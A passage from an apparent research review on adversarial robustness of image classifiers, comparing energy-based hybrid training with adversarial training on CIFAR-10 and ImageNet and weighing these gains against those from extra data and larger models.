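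With adversarial classification alone, the hybrid was more than seven points ahead of the best of the nine adversarially trained networks in the same study, so most of its advantage must have another source. The paper doesn't explain this difference and didn't test the hybrid with an attack designed for it.

Yin and colleagues built on a 2022 method by Yin, Li and Rohde, which replaced JEM's unstable sampler with PGD but couldn't generate images of a chosen class. The 2026 version starts from an adversarially trained classifier and continues adversarial training while also training the energy to separate real images from images made with PGD. The robust accuracies below are for straight-line budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet, so they can't be compared with figures at 8/255 or 4/255.

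| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial only | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| | Hybrid | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| | Hybrid | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-4 | Adversarial only | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
| | Hybrid | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |
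| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Large | Hybrid | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

In all three comparisons, the generated images improved greatly and robust accuracy changed by at most 0.02 points. Using more PGD steps to generate images on CIFAR-10 lowered the FID further, to 7.57, but also lowered robust accuracy to 74.65%. If a better model of natural images protected a classifier, robust accuracy should have risen at least somewhat here.

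The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recognising unnatural images makes a classifier robust, since this energy learns to recognise them. This is so even if, as a supporter of the density account could reply, the method learns only which images are natural and not a full density.

### How the gains compare with those from data and model size

The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, far above any network trained with DER or the quadratic bound. Those experiments used a small ResNet-18 and no extra images, so the improvements are more informative than the final scores. On CIFAR-10, DER added 2.3 points, the quadratic bound added 1.6 to PGD training, and energy alignment added at most 1.7 to the hybrid of Jiang and colleagues.

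Training on generated images can add much more. Among the public models, IKL scored 57.09% without them and 67.73% with them, though the two networks may differ in other ways. The amount of data and the size of the network also seem to matter. Jiang and colleagues list Better DM at 63.35% with a WideResNet-28-10 and one million generated images, more than seven points below the public model trained with the same method.

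This robustness takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the smaller Better DM model would need about 1,438 hours on one graphics card, compared with 67 hours for their own hybrid, which scored three points higher without generated images.

On ImageNet, the adversarially trained Swin Transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached 56.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. The hybrid of Jiang and colleagues scored 32.40%, but it has been tested only on 100 ImageNet classes, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The networks of Yin and colleagues show the effect of model size more clearly. With adversarial training alone, going from a ResNet-50 with 26 million weights to a WideResNet-50-4 with 223 million raised robust accuracy by 5.9 points.

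The hybrid ConvNeXt-Large was 10.6 points more robust than the WideResNet-50-4 despite having fewer weights, so size alone does not explain robustness. Energy training is unlikely to explain the difference, since it did not make the other two networks more robust.

Mirza and colleagues made much the same assessment in their 2024 paper, writing that, with few exceptions, the top methods had become more robust through more data or better architectures, and that progress in the training algorithm itself had stalled. They tested DER without extra data or other additions so that they could tell what caused any improvement. Whether DER would still improve a large network trained on millions of generated images is an open question.
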